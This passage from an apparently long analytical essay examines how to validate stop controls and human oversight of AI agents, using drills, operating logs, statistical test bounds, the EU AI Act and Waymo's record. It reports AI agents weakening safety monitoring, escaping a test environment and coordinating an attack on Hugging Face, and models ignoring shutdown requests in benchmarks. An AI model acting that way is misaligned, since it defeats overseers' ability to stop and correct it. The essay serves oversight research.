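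The results are less discouraging when people know something the AI does not. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with an AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to outperform both when people alone were better than the AI, but adding a person tended to make the result worse when the AI alone was better.

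An engineer supervising an agent probably has a harder task than these participants. A radiologist must give an answer for every image, whereas the engineer may watch the agent for weeks without needing to do anything. Some agent products have a "watch mode", which requires the user to supervise while the agent uses a sensitive website. Feng and colleagues caution that watch mode does not guarantee meaningful attention, because users may become complacent or distracted.

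### Whether human controllers are worth having

*The Law of Stop* makes a strong case against relying on human overseers. Overseers defer to a machine when it is wrong, override it when it is right, and lose attention when a process seldom needs them. The paper cites experiments in which AI models undermined the people checking them, partly because those people had grown inattentive and trusting. It also cites a study by the legal scholar Ben Green of 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. Green concluded that such policies make the algorithms seem legitimate by requiring a check that people cannot perform. When something goes wrong, the overseer may take the blame without having had real control.

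On this view, the safest design is often for the machine to stop itself and then call a person. This seems right when damage happens fast, given the take-over times described earlier.

One can reply that these failures depend on conditions a company can change. When the suggestion was wrong, experienced radiologists succeeded more than twice as often as less experienced ones. At Holland Park, a prompt announcement might have kept passengers on the train. The authority to order a shutdown can change too. US federal rules assign the emergency shutdown of a chemical plant to qualified operators, while the worker who sees the danger may only refuse to do the dangerous work. After a refinery fire in 2012, California required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown and let the operator in charge of the unit order one.

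None of these examples proves that the changes work for AI agents. The radiologists' experience took years to acquire, and the doctors in the other experiment were still vulnerable after 20 hours of training. Practice at catching the particular agent's mistakes may help more than general instruction, but the drills still need to test this.

The company can also test whether its engineers add anything by running the same 60 incidents with only an automatic monitor in charge. If the monitor alone responds correctly in 40 incidents, and the engineers and monitor together in 52, the engineers are clearly useful. If together they respond correctly in only 41, the company would do better to spend its money on the monitor. I expect the engineers to help most with the approved archive and the contractor's call, where the right response depends on knowledge that the monitor may lack.

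### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the designers of high-risk AI systems to make effective human oversight possible while the systems are in use (European Commission, *Article 14*, including the amendments of July 2026). The people assigned to oversight must be able, as appropriate and proportionate, to understand the system's capacities and limitations, monitor it for anomalies, and interpret, disregard or reverse its output. The same article requires the stop button or similar procedure discussed earlier.

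Article 14 names automation bias and requires providers to supply the system in a way that enables overseers to "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on its output. Awareness is a modest standard, since the doctors in the 2025 experiment had been trained in AI and still did worse with bad advice. The article sets no minimum rate at which overseers must catch errors. A provider might argue that a warning in the manual is sufficient, but results from a validation exercise would be much better evidence of effective oversight.

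These duties do not apply yet. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), Article 14 applies from 2 December 2027 to high-risk systems in areas such as recruitment, credit scoring and critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that the new dates are fixed, regardless of when the supporting technical standards are ready. Systems already in use by the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. An agent that maintains an ordinary company's servers would probably not count as high-risk.

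*The Law of Stop* surveys forty instruments, including laws, technical standards and company policies, and finds binding stop requirements in seven. They are the EU AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two Chinese measures on generative and human-like AI, two Korean framework acts, and Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence. Only three (the EU's, Vietnam's and one of Korea's) provide for stopping an AI system in operation. The other four provide for stopping a service or its use, for example by suspending the service or revoking a customer's licence.

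The proportion depends on how one counts. Thirteen of the forty are American state laws on companion chatbots, which address much the same problem. Counting them as one would make the proportion seven of 28. The list also includes voluntary principles and company policies, which could hardly contain a binding legal duty. It leaves out laws on particular activities, such as vehicle codes, some of which allow an authority to take an unsafe automated vehicle off the road.

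The content of the rules is a more serious problem than their number. None of the forty instruments specifies what a safe halt requires or what should follow it, so a company validating its stop control has to write its own acceptance criteria for both.

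## Retrospective validation from operating records

Drills show how engineers respond to staged incidents. After the server agent has worked for some months, the company also has records of real ones. Retrospective validation uses a system's operating records to judge whether the system has served its intended purpose. For controllability, the relevant records cover times when somebody used a control or should have used one.

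Retrospective validation uses records of whatever happened in operation, rather than situations that testers chose before release. Live monitoring uses much of the same data but responds to each event as it occurs, for example by pausing the agent when nobody answers an alarm. An accident investigation starts from one bad outcome and looks for its causes, while a retrospective review has to count successes as well as failures to show how often the controls work.

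In *Systematic Literature Review of Validation Methods for AI Systems* (2021), Myllyaho, Raatikainen and colleagues use "continuous validation" for measures that check an AI system after deployment, such as failure monitors and limits on its outputs. They consider these measures necessary because deployed systems meet situations that their developers never saw, and because a model can become outdated as the world changes. Only a few of the 90 papers they reviewed reported any of these measures.

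### Origins in medicine manufacturing

Drug makers were using the term "retrospective validation" long before TS 8200 applied it to AI. *Guideline on General Principles of Process Validation* (1987), from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), defines it as validating the process for a product already in distribution, using accumulated production, testing and control data. According to the guideline, a firm that sold a product without enough prior validation may be able to use its records to make up for this "in some measure". A firm that did validate its process can use data from later batches to build confidence in the process or discover that it needs correcting.

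The FDA warned that a list of passes and failures may be insufficient, because only measured values show how much a process varies. If engineers had to stop the server agent 20 times and always met the 25-second limit, a pass/fail record would show 20 passes. The measured delays might show a rise from eight seconds to 24, so the company could spot the problem before the first failure.

A firm also has to show that its measurements support the conclusions it draws from them. In one of the FDA's examples, a firm with accurate records of a steriliser's times and temperatures may still need to show that conditions were uniform throughout the chamber and that staff had loaded it properly in the earlier runs.

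Regulators later moved away from the first use. In 2011, the FDA replaced the guideline with guidance that has firms collect evidence from design through commercial production. The current Annex 15 of the European Commission's good manufacturing practice rules no longer accepts retrospective validation. It took effect in October 2015, according to *New EU GMP Annex 15 Revision published*, and FDAnews' *PIC/S Implements EU Risk-Management GMPs* reports that an international group of inspectorates adopted it too. A further revision is under way, and the European Medicines Agency's *Concept paper on the revision of the guidelines on Good Manufacturing Practice* (2026) opened for comments in February.

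The case against selling first and validating later also applies to AI agents. A company that skipped the drills and relied on operating records would learn about each fault only after it had affected live servers. Records are much more useful as a supplement to earlier tests, the FDA's second use for them.

### Six months of the server agent

ISO/IEC lists logging as one way to observe a system's states, and a system that keeps such logs should produce at least some of the evidence for a review.

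The company should choose the question and the period before anybody looks at the results. Otherwise, it could pick a period that begins just after a bad week. Suppose it asks how often, from January to June, engineers halted the agent within 25 seconds when it started doing damage. Its acceptance criterion is success on at least 90% of these occasions.

The reviewers then establish what was running, including the model and control software versions and the agent's instructions and permissions. They find that the company replaced the language model on 1 April and changed nothing else, so they keep the two halves of the period separate.

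Next, the reviewers collect every demand on the controls. The console's log contains 60 "pause" and "stop" commands, of which eight came from drills and 12 from engineers preparing for planned maintenance. Those 20 are evidence that the mechanism works, but the reviewers count them separately because nobody had to notice a problem first. In the other 40 cases, the agent was doing damage, and it halted in time in 38 (95%).

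However, the log contains only the commands that reached the control software. It has no entry if an engineer never noticed the damage, or pressed "stop" on a console that had lost its connection. One reviewer therefore searches the servers' logs for changes that were not part of any assigned job, while another goes through staff requests to restore lost files. The first finds eight incidents that are missing from the console's log and the second finds five. Four are on both lists, which makes nine in all. In six, nobody noticed the damage at the time, in two the console was disconnected, and in one a contractor phoned but nobody answered. The agent carried on for more than 25 seconds in all nine.

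Two people should classify each occasion independently, using written rules and without knowing which model was running. Suppose they agree on these results:

| Occasions when the agent started doing damage | Old model, January to March | New model, April to June |
|---|---|---|
| Halted within 25 seconds | 27 | 11 |
| Halted later, after a logged command | 1 | 1 |
| No command in the console's log | 2 | 7 |
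| Total | 30 | 19 |
| Success rate from the console's log | 96% | 92% |
| Success rate from all known occasions | 90% | 58% |

Both models pass if the reviewers use only the console's log. If they include the missing incidents, the old model just meets the criterion and the new one fails badly. The combined rate of 78% describes neither model. A manager who saw only the log might have thought the new model was an improvement, because the number of stops for damage fell from 28 to 12.

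The overlap between the two searches gives a rough estimate of how many incidents both reviewers missed. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's list, four incidents out of eight. If the five incidents the second reviewer found in total were also half of all the unlogged incidents, there were ten. The two reviewers found nine between them, so one is still missing. The true number is probably higher, because both methods find large deletions more easily than small ones. Neither search would reveal whether the agent had copied customers' data without changing any files.

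The company could then return to the old model, restrict the new one's permissions, or add a better alarm and repeat the review after three months. It should fix the console's connection in any case, because a stop button that doesn't work would be unacceptable even if the success rate were above 90%.

### How operating records can mislead

An operating record may show no control failures because no one needed to intervene. If nobody needed to stop the agent between January and June, the record for those six months is no evidence that anyone could have stopped it. A few successful interventions are only weak evidence that the controls work, and the next section quantifies how weak.

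Near misses are easy to leave out because they cause no loss. Suppose the agent starts deleting the wrong folder but has permission to delete only three unimportant files in it. Nobody asks for the files back, and the incident ends without an engineer issuing a command. It should still count as a demand that the engineers missed, because the agent may have permission to delete the rest next time.

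Successful interventions hide evidence in a different way. If an engineer stops the agent at the start of an unusual deletion, nobody sees whether the deletion would have done any harm, so the reviewers can't easily tell a necessary stop from an unnecessary one. They could run the agent's remaining commands on a replica of the servers. This works for commands that the agent had already issued, but it is less reliable for later ones, because the model might produce different commands each time. (Developers also replay recorded sessions as disguised tests, a use that a later section covers.)

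A change of model or use can make old records irrelevant. The FDA described a tablet maker that switches to another type of blender, assumes it performs like the old one, and keeps the same mixing times. The tablets may then vary significantly in strength. In its guideline, the FDA warned against relying on perceived similarities without testing them, and recommended validating a process again after changes that could affect the product. For the server agent, moving to the payroll servers could matter as much as a new model, even if its software stays the same.

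Finally, the system under review may be able to alter its own records, and it could do so without any intention to deceive. The server agent's job includes clearing full disks, and old log files are an obvious thing to delete. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring.

Log entries are also likely to go missing when control fails, because a network failure that leaves the agent out of control may also stop its entries from arriving. If the reviewers drop periods with missing data, they will tend to drop the failures. They should treat each gap as a possible failure until other evidence rules it out. The company can make this easier by numbering the entries and sending copies to storage that the agent has no password for.

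Even a complete and unaltered record can measure the wrong thing. The FDA described a firm that used purified water in a skin medicine and relied on the purifier's indicator to decide when to service it. The indicator measured electrical conductivity, not bacteria, and the product became contaminated with bacteria. Similarly, a console can accurately record when the control software enters "stopped" without showing whether the agent's background jobs have ended, which may be what the company needs to know.

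### California's disengagement reports

California has required operating records of this kind since 2014. Companies that test driverless cars on its public roads must report "disengagements" every year, meaning incidents in which a safety driver takes control because of a technical failure or another concern. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) published the latest reports with *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026), which covers the year to November 2025.

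The DMV says that the disengagement reports are not designed for comparing companies, which makes miles per disengagement a poor basis for ranking them. The reports leave out simulations, private roads and testing in other states. They also leave out cars operating under a deployment permit, so the data exclude a company's most mature operations.

It was also unclear what companies had to count. The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* limited "disengagement" to cases where the technology had failed or safe operation required the driver to take over. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, which explains the state's new rules, describes the old requirement as covering any deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones. The same drive could produce very different totals under these two readings. Even under the narrower one, someone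 had to judge whether safety had required the driver to take over.

Disengagement reports are also limited as evidence of controllability. A disengagement is a control transfer, so the reports show how often people used the control but little about how often it failed. If a driver should have taken over but did not, there was no disengagement to report, although a resulting crash might appear in other records. A falling number of disengagements could therefore mean that the cars had improved or that the drivers had become less attentive.

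California adopted its new rules on 28 April 2026 (DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026) and is phasing some of them in. The rules no longer require disengagement reports, which the DMV concluded had not provided meaningful safety insights. Companies must instead report system failures, immobilised vehicles and hard braking, among other things. A system failure is a malfunction that prevents the car from reliably doing its part of the driving. For tests with a safety driver, companies report the failures that made the driver take over.

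This should remove many routine takeovers from the data, but it may also remove some near misses. A driver might take over because the car is approaching a cyclist too fast, and the company might then conclude that nothing had malfunctioned. Identifying hard braking requires less judgement. The version the DMV proposed in February defined it as losing at least 3 metres per second of speed while slowing at more than 5 m/s² for at least half a second, on a road with a limit of 35 miles per hour or more. A sensor can measure all of this, but the measurements don't show whether the car braked hard because of its own mistake or somebody else's.

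Under the new rules, the California DMV also uses operating records to decide whether a company may move to the next stage. The DMV's *Order to Adopt* requires a company that wants to test without a driver in the seat to first report its miles with one. The company must also report every system failure from the previous year with all the contributing factors, and the hard braking that occurred in the same or comparable operating conditions. These records are only part of the evidence, because the application must also include a safety case, a structured argument that the system does not pose an unreasonable risk.

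### "Proven in use" arguments

Functional safety is the part of a system's safety that depends on its control and protection equipment working correctly. Engineers in this field call their argument from past operation "proven in use". IEC 61508, the main international standard for safety-related electronic and programmable systems, allows manufacturers to use this argument to justify including an existing component in a safety function even if the component's developers did not follow the standard's procedures.

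A long service record qualifies a component only if its function is restricted and clearly specified and the operating records concern the same configuration. The earlier conditions of use must also be close to the planned ones, and the manufacturer must analyse and test any differences. Failure detection and reporting must have been effective, because unreported failures make a component look more reliable than it is. Together, the evidence must show that dangerous design faults are unlikely enough for the level of safety the function requires.

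The relay that cuts the server agent's network connection could probably meet these conditions. It does one thing, and its manufacturer may have sold thousands of identical units to customers who use them in much the same way. The control software might also meet them if the company leaves it unchanged for long enough, but each new version would have to be assessed again.

A language model is a poor candidate because its function is almost unrestricted. Millions of sessions spent drafting e-mails are little evidence of whether the model will stop halfway through moving a database, even though a popular model handles more sessions in a day than most industrial components handle demands in decades. In ShutdownMod, changing only the wording altered how often some models obeyed. Reporting is also weak, since a user whose request to stop has no effect may close the window without reporting it.

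A supplier could make a narrower claim that covers only one version of the model, one set of instructions, one form of stop request, and sessions in which the model was maintaining servers. With enough recorded stop requests, that claim might satisfy the conditions. It would probably soon be out of date, because suppliers often replace their models.

### Collections of AI incidents

Public reports of AI incidents cover many more systems than one company's records. *The Law of Stop* uses about 1,400 reported incidents of harm. Two language models from different laboratories coded each incident separately, under a protocol fixed in advance. Of the 1,213 incidents the paper retained, roughly 80% involved no stop.

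The analysis also covered what was missing in cases where a stop would have been possible. For informational, economic and societal harms, it was mostly legal or institutional, such as the authority to order a stop. For physical harms and for AI agents, it was mostly the technical means to carry one out. This suggests that functional tests of the controls are especially important for agents, and that a better stop button would have made little difference to many of the other harms.

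A collection of harmful incidents leaves out the cases in which somebody stopped the system before it did harm, so the 80% figure is not the failure rate of stop controls. Suppose that 10,000 AI systems malfunction and their operators stop 9,000 of them in time. The other 1,000 do harm, and people stop 200 of them only afterward. A collection of the harmful incidents would show no stop in 80% of cases, even though people stopped 92% of the malfunctioning systems.

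The figure could also mislead in the other direction, because the collection omits harms that nobody noticed or reported, and those presumably involved even fewer stops. Reports may not mention a stop that took place, and two language models can make the same mistake when a report is vague. The collection is more useful for finding out what kinds of control people lacked than for estimating how often controls work. To estimate that, researchers would need the operators' own records, including those of uneventful operation.

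### Keeping the records and letting others check them

The EU AI Act will make some of this record-keeping compulsory. Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to run post-market monitoring, collecting and analysing data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime. Providers must use the data to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements, including the human oversight rules of Article 14. A provider could therefore include a review like the one for the server agent in its monitoring.

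High-risk systems must record events automatically, and providers and users must generally keep the logs under their control for at least six months. That may be too short for controls that people seldom use. If operators need an emergency stop about once every two years, a company that deletes its logs after six months will usually have no cases to review. It could keep the full logs of every stop for longer and delete the rest.

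Providers must report serious incidents to the authorities, including deaths, serious damage to property and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A stop command that failed without causing such harm would generally not have to be reported. The authorities' files will therefore have some of the same gaps as public incident collections, unless regulators also ask for the monitoring data.

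A company that reviews its own records has an interest in the result, and it may not hold all the relevant records. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *The Law of Stop*, Hugging Face ended the attack before anyone there knew who was behind it, and OpenAI needed another four days to establish that its agents were responsible. A review that used only OpenAI's logs of its own stop commands would have missed Hugging Face's successful stop.

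The first public account described a single system straying from its task. In August, a technical report from OpenAI and an investigation by two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, replaced that account. They found that roughly 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and that 700 had joined the attack. A reviewer who relied on the first account would have misclassified the incident.

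*The Law of Stop* proposes giving supervising authorities and independent evaluators an enforceable right to the evidence that a decision to stop must rest on. So far, access to the leading American laboratories depends largely on agreements with the companies. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators in the laboratories, and the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed it the same day. Anthropic has since given METR staff access similar to that of its employees, and OpenAI has made agreements with four outside assessors. Both companies can redact some information from the published reports.

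The usefulness of retrospective validation depends on which records the evaluators can see. If a company gives them a file of known incidents, they can check how it classified each one, but they cannot find the demands it missed. To find those, they need the raw logs from a period they choose, including days when nothing seems to have gone wrong. It may be sensible to redact the details of an attack, but if a report also omits the number of demands, readers cannot work out how often the controls failed.

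## How much a finite set of tests can show

Even complete logs record only the demands that occurred, and a test programme includes only those that testers chose. The server agent will also face demands found in neither. How well its past results predict its behaviour on those demands depends on the number of trials, how similar the trials are to one another, and how closely they resemble later use.

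### Why tests cannot cover every situation

The argument that testing is never complete starts with the number of possible situations. Suppose testers describe each typed request to stop the server agent by six factors: the task, the agent's progress on it, the wording of the request, the channel it arrives through, the server load and the agent's standing instructions. If each factor has five possible values, there are 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations.

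| Factors with five values each | Combinations | Time needed at one trial a second |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 15,625 | 4.3 hours |
| 10 | 9.8 million | 113 days |
| 20 | 95 trillion | 3 million years |

Even this is a crude description, because a request can consist of any sentence at all.

The argument that there are too many situations to test also assumes that a learned system can behave differently in similar situations. If similar situations always gave similar results, one test could cover many of them, just as an engineer who has loaded a bridge with 40 tonnes does not need to try 39. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, made the same point about conventional software, which fails on specific, non-obvious combinations of events rather than under too much of some identifiable stress.

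Language models can be just as irregular. When Biyani and colleagues tested Kimi K3 on Terminal-Bench 2, it failed to comply with 0.6% of the requests that cited a human overseer's emergency halt and 11.3% of those that cited a scheduled shutdown. Both kinds of request told it to cease activity and terminate immediately. On SWE-chat, however, four of the seven models gave no non-compliant replies to any of the six wordings. The argument holds as long as some exceptions exist that testers cannot locate in advance.

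Its last premise is that situations will come up in use that nobody listed. For example, the company might install a new kind of database, or another firm's agent might start working on the same servers.

Two of these premises, the number of situations and the irregular behaviour, make it impossible to check everything, but testers can still estimate a failure rate from a random sample. A pollster likewise does not have to interview every voter or assume that neighbours vote alike. Situations missing from the list are a bigger problem, because a random sample drawn from the list can never include them.

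### What a run without failures shows

Suppose that each trial fails with the same probability p, independently of the others. The probability that n trials all pass is then (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is large, a long run of passes is unlikely, so the tester looks for the value of p at which the run would happen only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If a system passes n independent tests without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For large n, this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

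| Trials, all passed | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 29,956 | 0.01% |

If engineers tried to stop the server agent five times in six months and succeeded every time, that record would still be consistent with a control that fails almost half the time. Showing that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes 29,956 trials without a failure, or about three weeks of testing at one trial a minute.

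If one trial fails, the tester needs about 47,400 trials to support the same claim. The tester should decide beforehand whether to allow for a failure, because adding trials until the result looks good may pass a control that should fail. If the company instead repairs the fault, the count should normally start again from zero. Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much worse a bad repair can make a program.

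Whether a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 is good enough depends on the number of demands. A company that stops or pauses its agent 120 times a year would expect one failure in about 83 years, but a supplier with 10,000 such customers would expect 120 failures every year.

### When 3,000 trials count as 50

Fable 5 on Terminal-Bench 2 and Grok 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified each had no non-compliant replies in 3,000 trials. If those trials were independent, the non-compliance rate would be below 0.1%. But Biyani and colleagues used only 50 tasks per benchmark and inserted 60 requests into each task. If a model's response depends mainly on the task, most of the 60 trials on that task add little information beyond the first.

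Treating each task as a single trial gives 50 passes and an upper bound of 5.8% on the share of similar tasks with at least one failure among their 60 requests. In the worst case, a model that fails in a task ignores every request in it, so up to 5.8% of all requests could fail. The bound on the failure rate per request therefore lies between 0.1% and 5.8%, depending on how strongly failures cluster within tasks.

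Results from the models that did fail give some idea of how much failures cluster within tasks. DeepSeek V4 Pro's failure rate on SWE-bench Verified was 3.6%, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5% to 6.2% after allowing for this clustering. For 3,000 independent trials, the interval would be about 2.9% to 4.3%. The wider interval is roughly what 240 independent trials would give. Kimi K3's failures on Terminal-Bench 2 hardly clustered, so its trials were nearly as informative as the same number of independent trials.

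Nobody can make this comparison for a model with no observed failures. If Fable 5's rare failures clustered as much as DeepSeek's did, its bound would be about 1.2%. The study computes its intervals by repeatedly resampling whole tasks, so a model with no observed failures always gets an interval of exactly zero. Biyani and colleagues therefore warn that such an interval does not establish zero risk.

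Adding more requests to the same 50 tasks would not lower the 5.8% per-task bound. The researchers would need 2,995 different tasks to lower it to 0.1%. The intervals also allow for variation between tasks but treat the six wordings as fixed, so they do not cover a seventh wording.

### Matching the tests to use

A bound applies only to the mix of situations from which the trials were drawn. The mix that matters is the operational profile, meaning the situations that arise in use and how often each occurs. For a stop control, this profile can differ greatly from that of the agent's ordinary work, because engineers seldom stop an agent that is working well.

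Suppose that 80% of real stop requests come during incidents, but only 5% of the trials simulate one. The agent ignores one request in 50 during incidents and none at other times. A set of 300 trials then has a 74% chance of containing no failures, in which case the tester would report a failure rate below 1%. In real use, the agent would ignore 1.6% of requests. The tester's formula is correct, but the estimate is too low because incidents are much rarer in the trials than in real use.

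One remedy is to report the results separately for each situation and weight them by how often each occurs in use. If those frequencies change later, the company can change the weights without repeating the trials. This doesn't work for situations the trials left out, because they have no results to weight.

Testers also can't easily use a result from one environment to predict the result in another. Littlewood and Strigini noted that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knew how to predict the difference. Fable 5's missed stops, for example, rose from 6% to 23% without the signature check, so a supplier who tested the agent with the check would know little about how often it would miss stops for a customer who left the check out.

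Operating records can suggest how often unlisted situations will arise. Suppose the company sorts 1,000 recorded demands into kinds and finds 12 kinds that occurred exactly once. If one record were removed at random, there would be a 12 in 1,000 chance that none of the remaining records was of the same kind. By the same reasoning, about 1.2% of future demands should be of a kind the company has not seen. Statisticians call this the Good–Turing estimate.

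If the company knows nothing about how the agent responds to new kinds of demand, it cannot justify claiming an overall failure rate much below 1.2%, however many trials it runs on the familiar kinds. The estimate depends on how finely the reviewers sort the records. It also assumes that the mix of demands stays the same, so a move to the payroll servers could make it far too low.

### Requirements too strict to test

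An often-quoted requirement in civil aviation allows fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini cite a calculation that, even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test a similar requirement. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, testers running a single copy would wait more than a million years, on average, for one failure. With 10,000 copies they would wait 114 years.

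Repairing faults as they appear doesn't shorten testing enough, because the frequent faults show up early and each of the remaining ones takes longer to find. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

They also asked what a period without failures should lead somebody to expect if that person had no earlier opinion about the system. After t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another t hours is

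t₀ / (t₀ + t).

A program that has run for 1,000 hours therefore has an even chance of running for another 1,000, and a 10% chance of running for another 9,000. To justify even odds of a billion more hours, testers would have to observe a billion hours first.

Stop controls have an advantage here because testers can use them far more often than operators do. Butler and Finelli calculated that a flight computer with ten inputs a second would need 1.14 million years of testing, but a system with one input a month would need only 16 days if each test took a tenth of a second. They left such slow systems outside the scope of their paper and warned that checking a result can take longer than producing it. For a stop command test, setting up a half-finished database move and inspecting it afterwards might take several minutes. Even so, 30,000 trials are feasible, and Biyani and colleagues ran more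 than twice as many.

For a claimed failure rate such as 1 in 10,000, the realism of the trials is a bigger obstacle than their number. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back at their earlier paper and found its message still valid, although faster computers had made very extensive simulated testing possible. The doubt then shifts to the test equipment and the test oracle. If there is a 1% chance that the oracle never registers a failed stop, a million passes cannot justify more than about 99% confidence in the claim.

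Littlewood and Strigini corrected readers who credited them with a fixed limit, such as 1 in 10,000, on the reliability anyone can demonstrate. The limit depends on the system and the available evidence.

### Waymo's 271 million miles

The most public use of the zero-failure formula has been in the debate over driverless cars. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, used the American rate of 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles as its benchmark. To show at 95% confidence that its cars' death rate was no higher, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. This would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, running day and night at 25 miles per hour. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

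"Driving to Safety", a RAND report, concluded that companies could not establish the safety of self-driving cars by test-driving alone before offering them to the public. But injuries are far more common than deaths, so a few million miles without an injury could be enough to show that the cars' injury rate is no higher than that of human drivers.

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's driverless taxis had driven almost exactly the distance in RAND's example. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports 271 million miles with no human driver, with 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse. These figures come from Waymo, but a separate Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study of about 50 million miles found 68% fewer crashes, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often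 than human drivers* (2026).

Waymo's miles now provide substantial evidence on injuries, which is a strong argument against pessimism about what driving can show. But Waymo collected them while running a taxi service, so they do not show that anyone could collect as many before release.

The evidence on deaths is much weaker. At the human rate in RAND's report, there would be about three deaths in 271 million miles. *Data*, an article on Waymo's record in Phoenix, mentions one death in federal crash reports for the year to May 2026. A motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell, and was hit by another car. Waymo's car may not have been at fault, but RAND's benchmark counts deaths regardless of fault. Even if this was the only death in all those miles, a fleet as deadly as human drivers would have at most one death over the same distance about 21% of the time. Clubic's *Waymo affirme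 avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* notes that Waymo still has too few miles to analyse fatal crashes separately.

The comparison is also limited to city streets. Waymo began driverless freeway service in California in November 2025 (Engadget, *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*). It paused freeway rides in May 2026 after cars drove into construction zones, recalled about 3,800 vehicles in June and returned to the freeways in July. Kelety (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* that three cars entered another construction zone on 5 November.

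The next day, a Waymo car tried to get round highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic on a San Francisco freeway to clear debris. Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break* reports that several officers had to block the car with their vehicles before it stayed back. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November, and Waymo suspended freeway rides in its other markets too.

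Of these events, the encounter with the patrol matters most for controllability, because the officers were trying to control the car from outside and it did not respond at first. The 271 million miles are poor evidence about such encounters because they were driven on different roads, and a crash rate does not count cases where a car fails to obey an officer but hits nothing. Infobae reports a related criticism from Phil Koopman, a specialist in autonomous-vehicle safety, that overall safety figures can make unusual cases seem less important.

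The November events are consistent with the injury figures. Waymo reported no injuries or collisions in the construction zones, and its cars may well be safer than human drivers on the streets where it collected its data. But the events show how hard it is to test a repair. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the events followed corrective action Waymo had taken over the incidents in May. Driving correctly through the May construction zones again would be weak evidence that the cars could handle a new one with different signs and barriers.

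### Testing combinations of a few factors

Testers who choose combinations carefully can cover much more than a random sample of the same size would. With six factors of five values each, 25 well-chosen trials include every possible pair of values, and 125 include every possible set of three. The number of trials needed grows slowly with the number of factors, so fewer than 100 trials can cover all pairs among 20 such factors. This method, called combinatorial testing, works well when a failure depends on only two or three factors, as many bugs in conventional software do.

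Some failures of language models fit this pattern. The two wordings that Qwen 3.8 27B disobeyed most were the production outage, with a non-compliance rate of 27.5% on Terminal-Bench 2, and the plain "stop now", with 18.2% on SWE-chat. On SWE-bench Verified, their rates were only 0.4% and 0.2%. A tester who tried all six wordings on SWE-bench Verified alone would have found no rate above 2.2%. Testing every wording in every setting would have covered both weak points.

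A test set can include a weak point without detecting it, because a combination that fails 27.5% of the time will pass a single trial almost three times out of four. Running each trial ten times raises the chance of seeing at least one failure to 96%, but increases the number of trials from 25 to 250. The method can still miss a failure that needs four factors at once, and it does not test factors that nobody thought to include. It also gives rare and common combinations similar weight, so the share of failed trials is not an estimate of the failure rate in use.

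### Restricting where the agent may work

The company could allow fewer situations instead of testing more. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) starts from the premise that no system can be dependable in all respects and under all conditions, so a useful claim of dependability has to state which respects and conditions it covers. The company could list the tasks the agent may do and the conditions in which it may do them, and have the control software refuse everything else. It could then build a catalogue of test scenarios for the listed tasks and conditions.

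This is the most direct answer to unlisted situations because it prevents some of them. It also reduces the number of combinations. If every stop request uses the same sentence and channel, two of the six factors disappear and 15,625 combinations become 625.

Restricting an agent's domain makes the agent less useful. The restriction also depends on something recognising when the agent has reached the edge of that domain. A ban on freeways is easy to enforce because freeways are on the map, but a ban on construction zones would require the car to recognise them, which Waymo's cars had failed to do.

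Imperfect enforcement of the domain's limits can outweigh the benefit of careful tests. Suppose the failure rate inside the domain is at most 0.01%, but one demand in 1,000 comes from outside it, and the company doesn't know how the agent would respond to those demands. The overall failure rate could then be as high as 0.11%, eleven times the figure from the tests.

### Searching for failures

Random trials mostly test easy cases. Suppose one stop request in 1,000 arrives while the agent is reading a damaged log file, and the agent ignores 20% of those requests. Random testing would produce one such failure per 5,000 trials on average. A tester who suspected that damaged logs cause failures could run 100 trials with them and expect about 20 failures.

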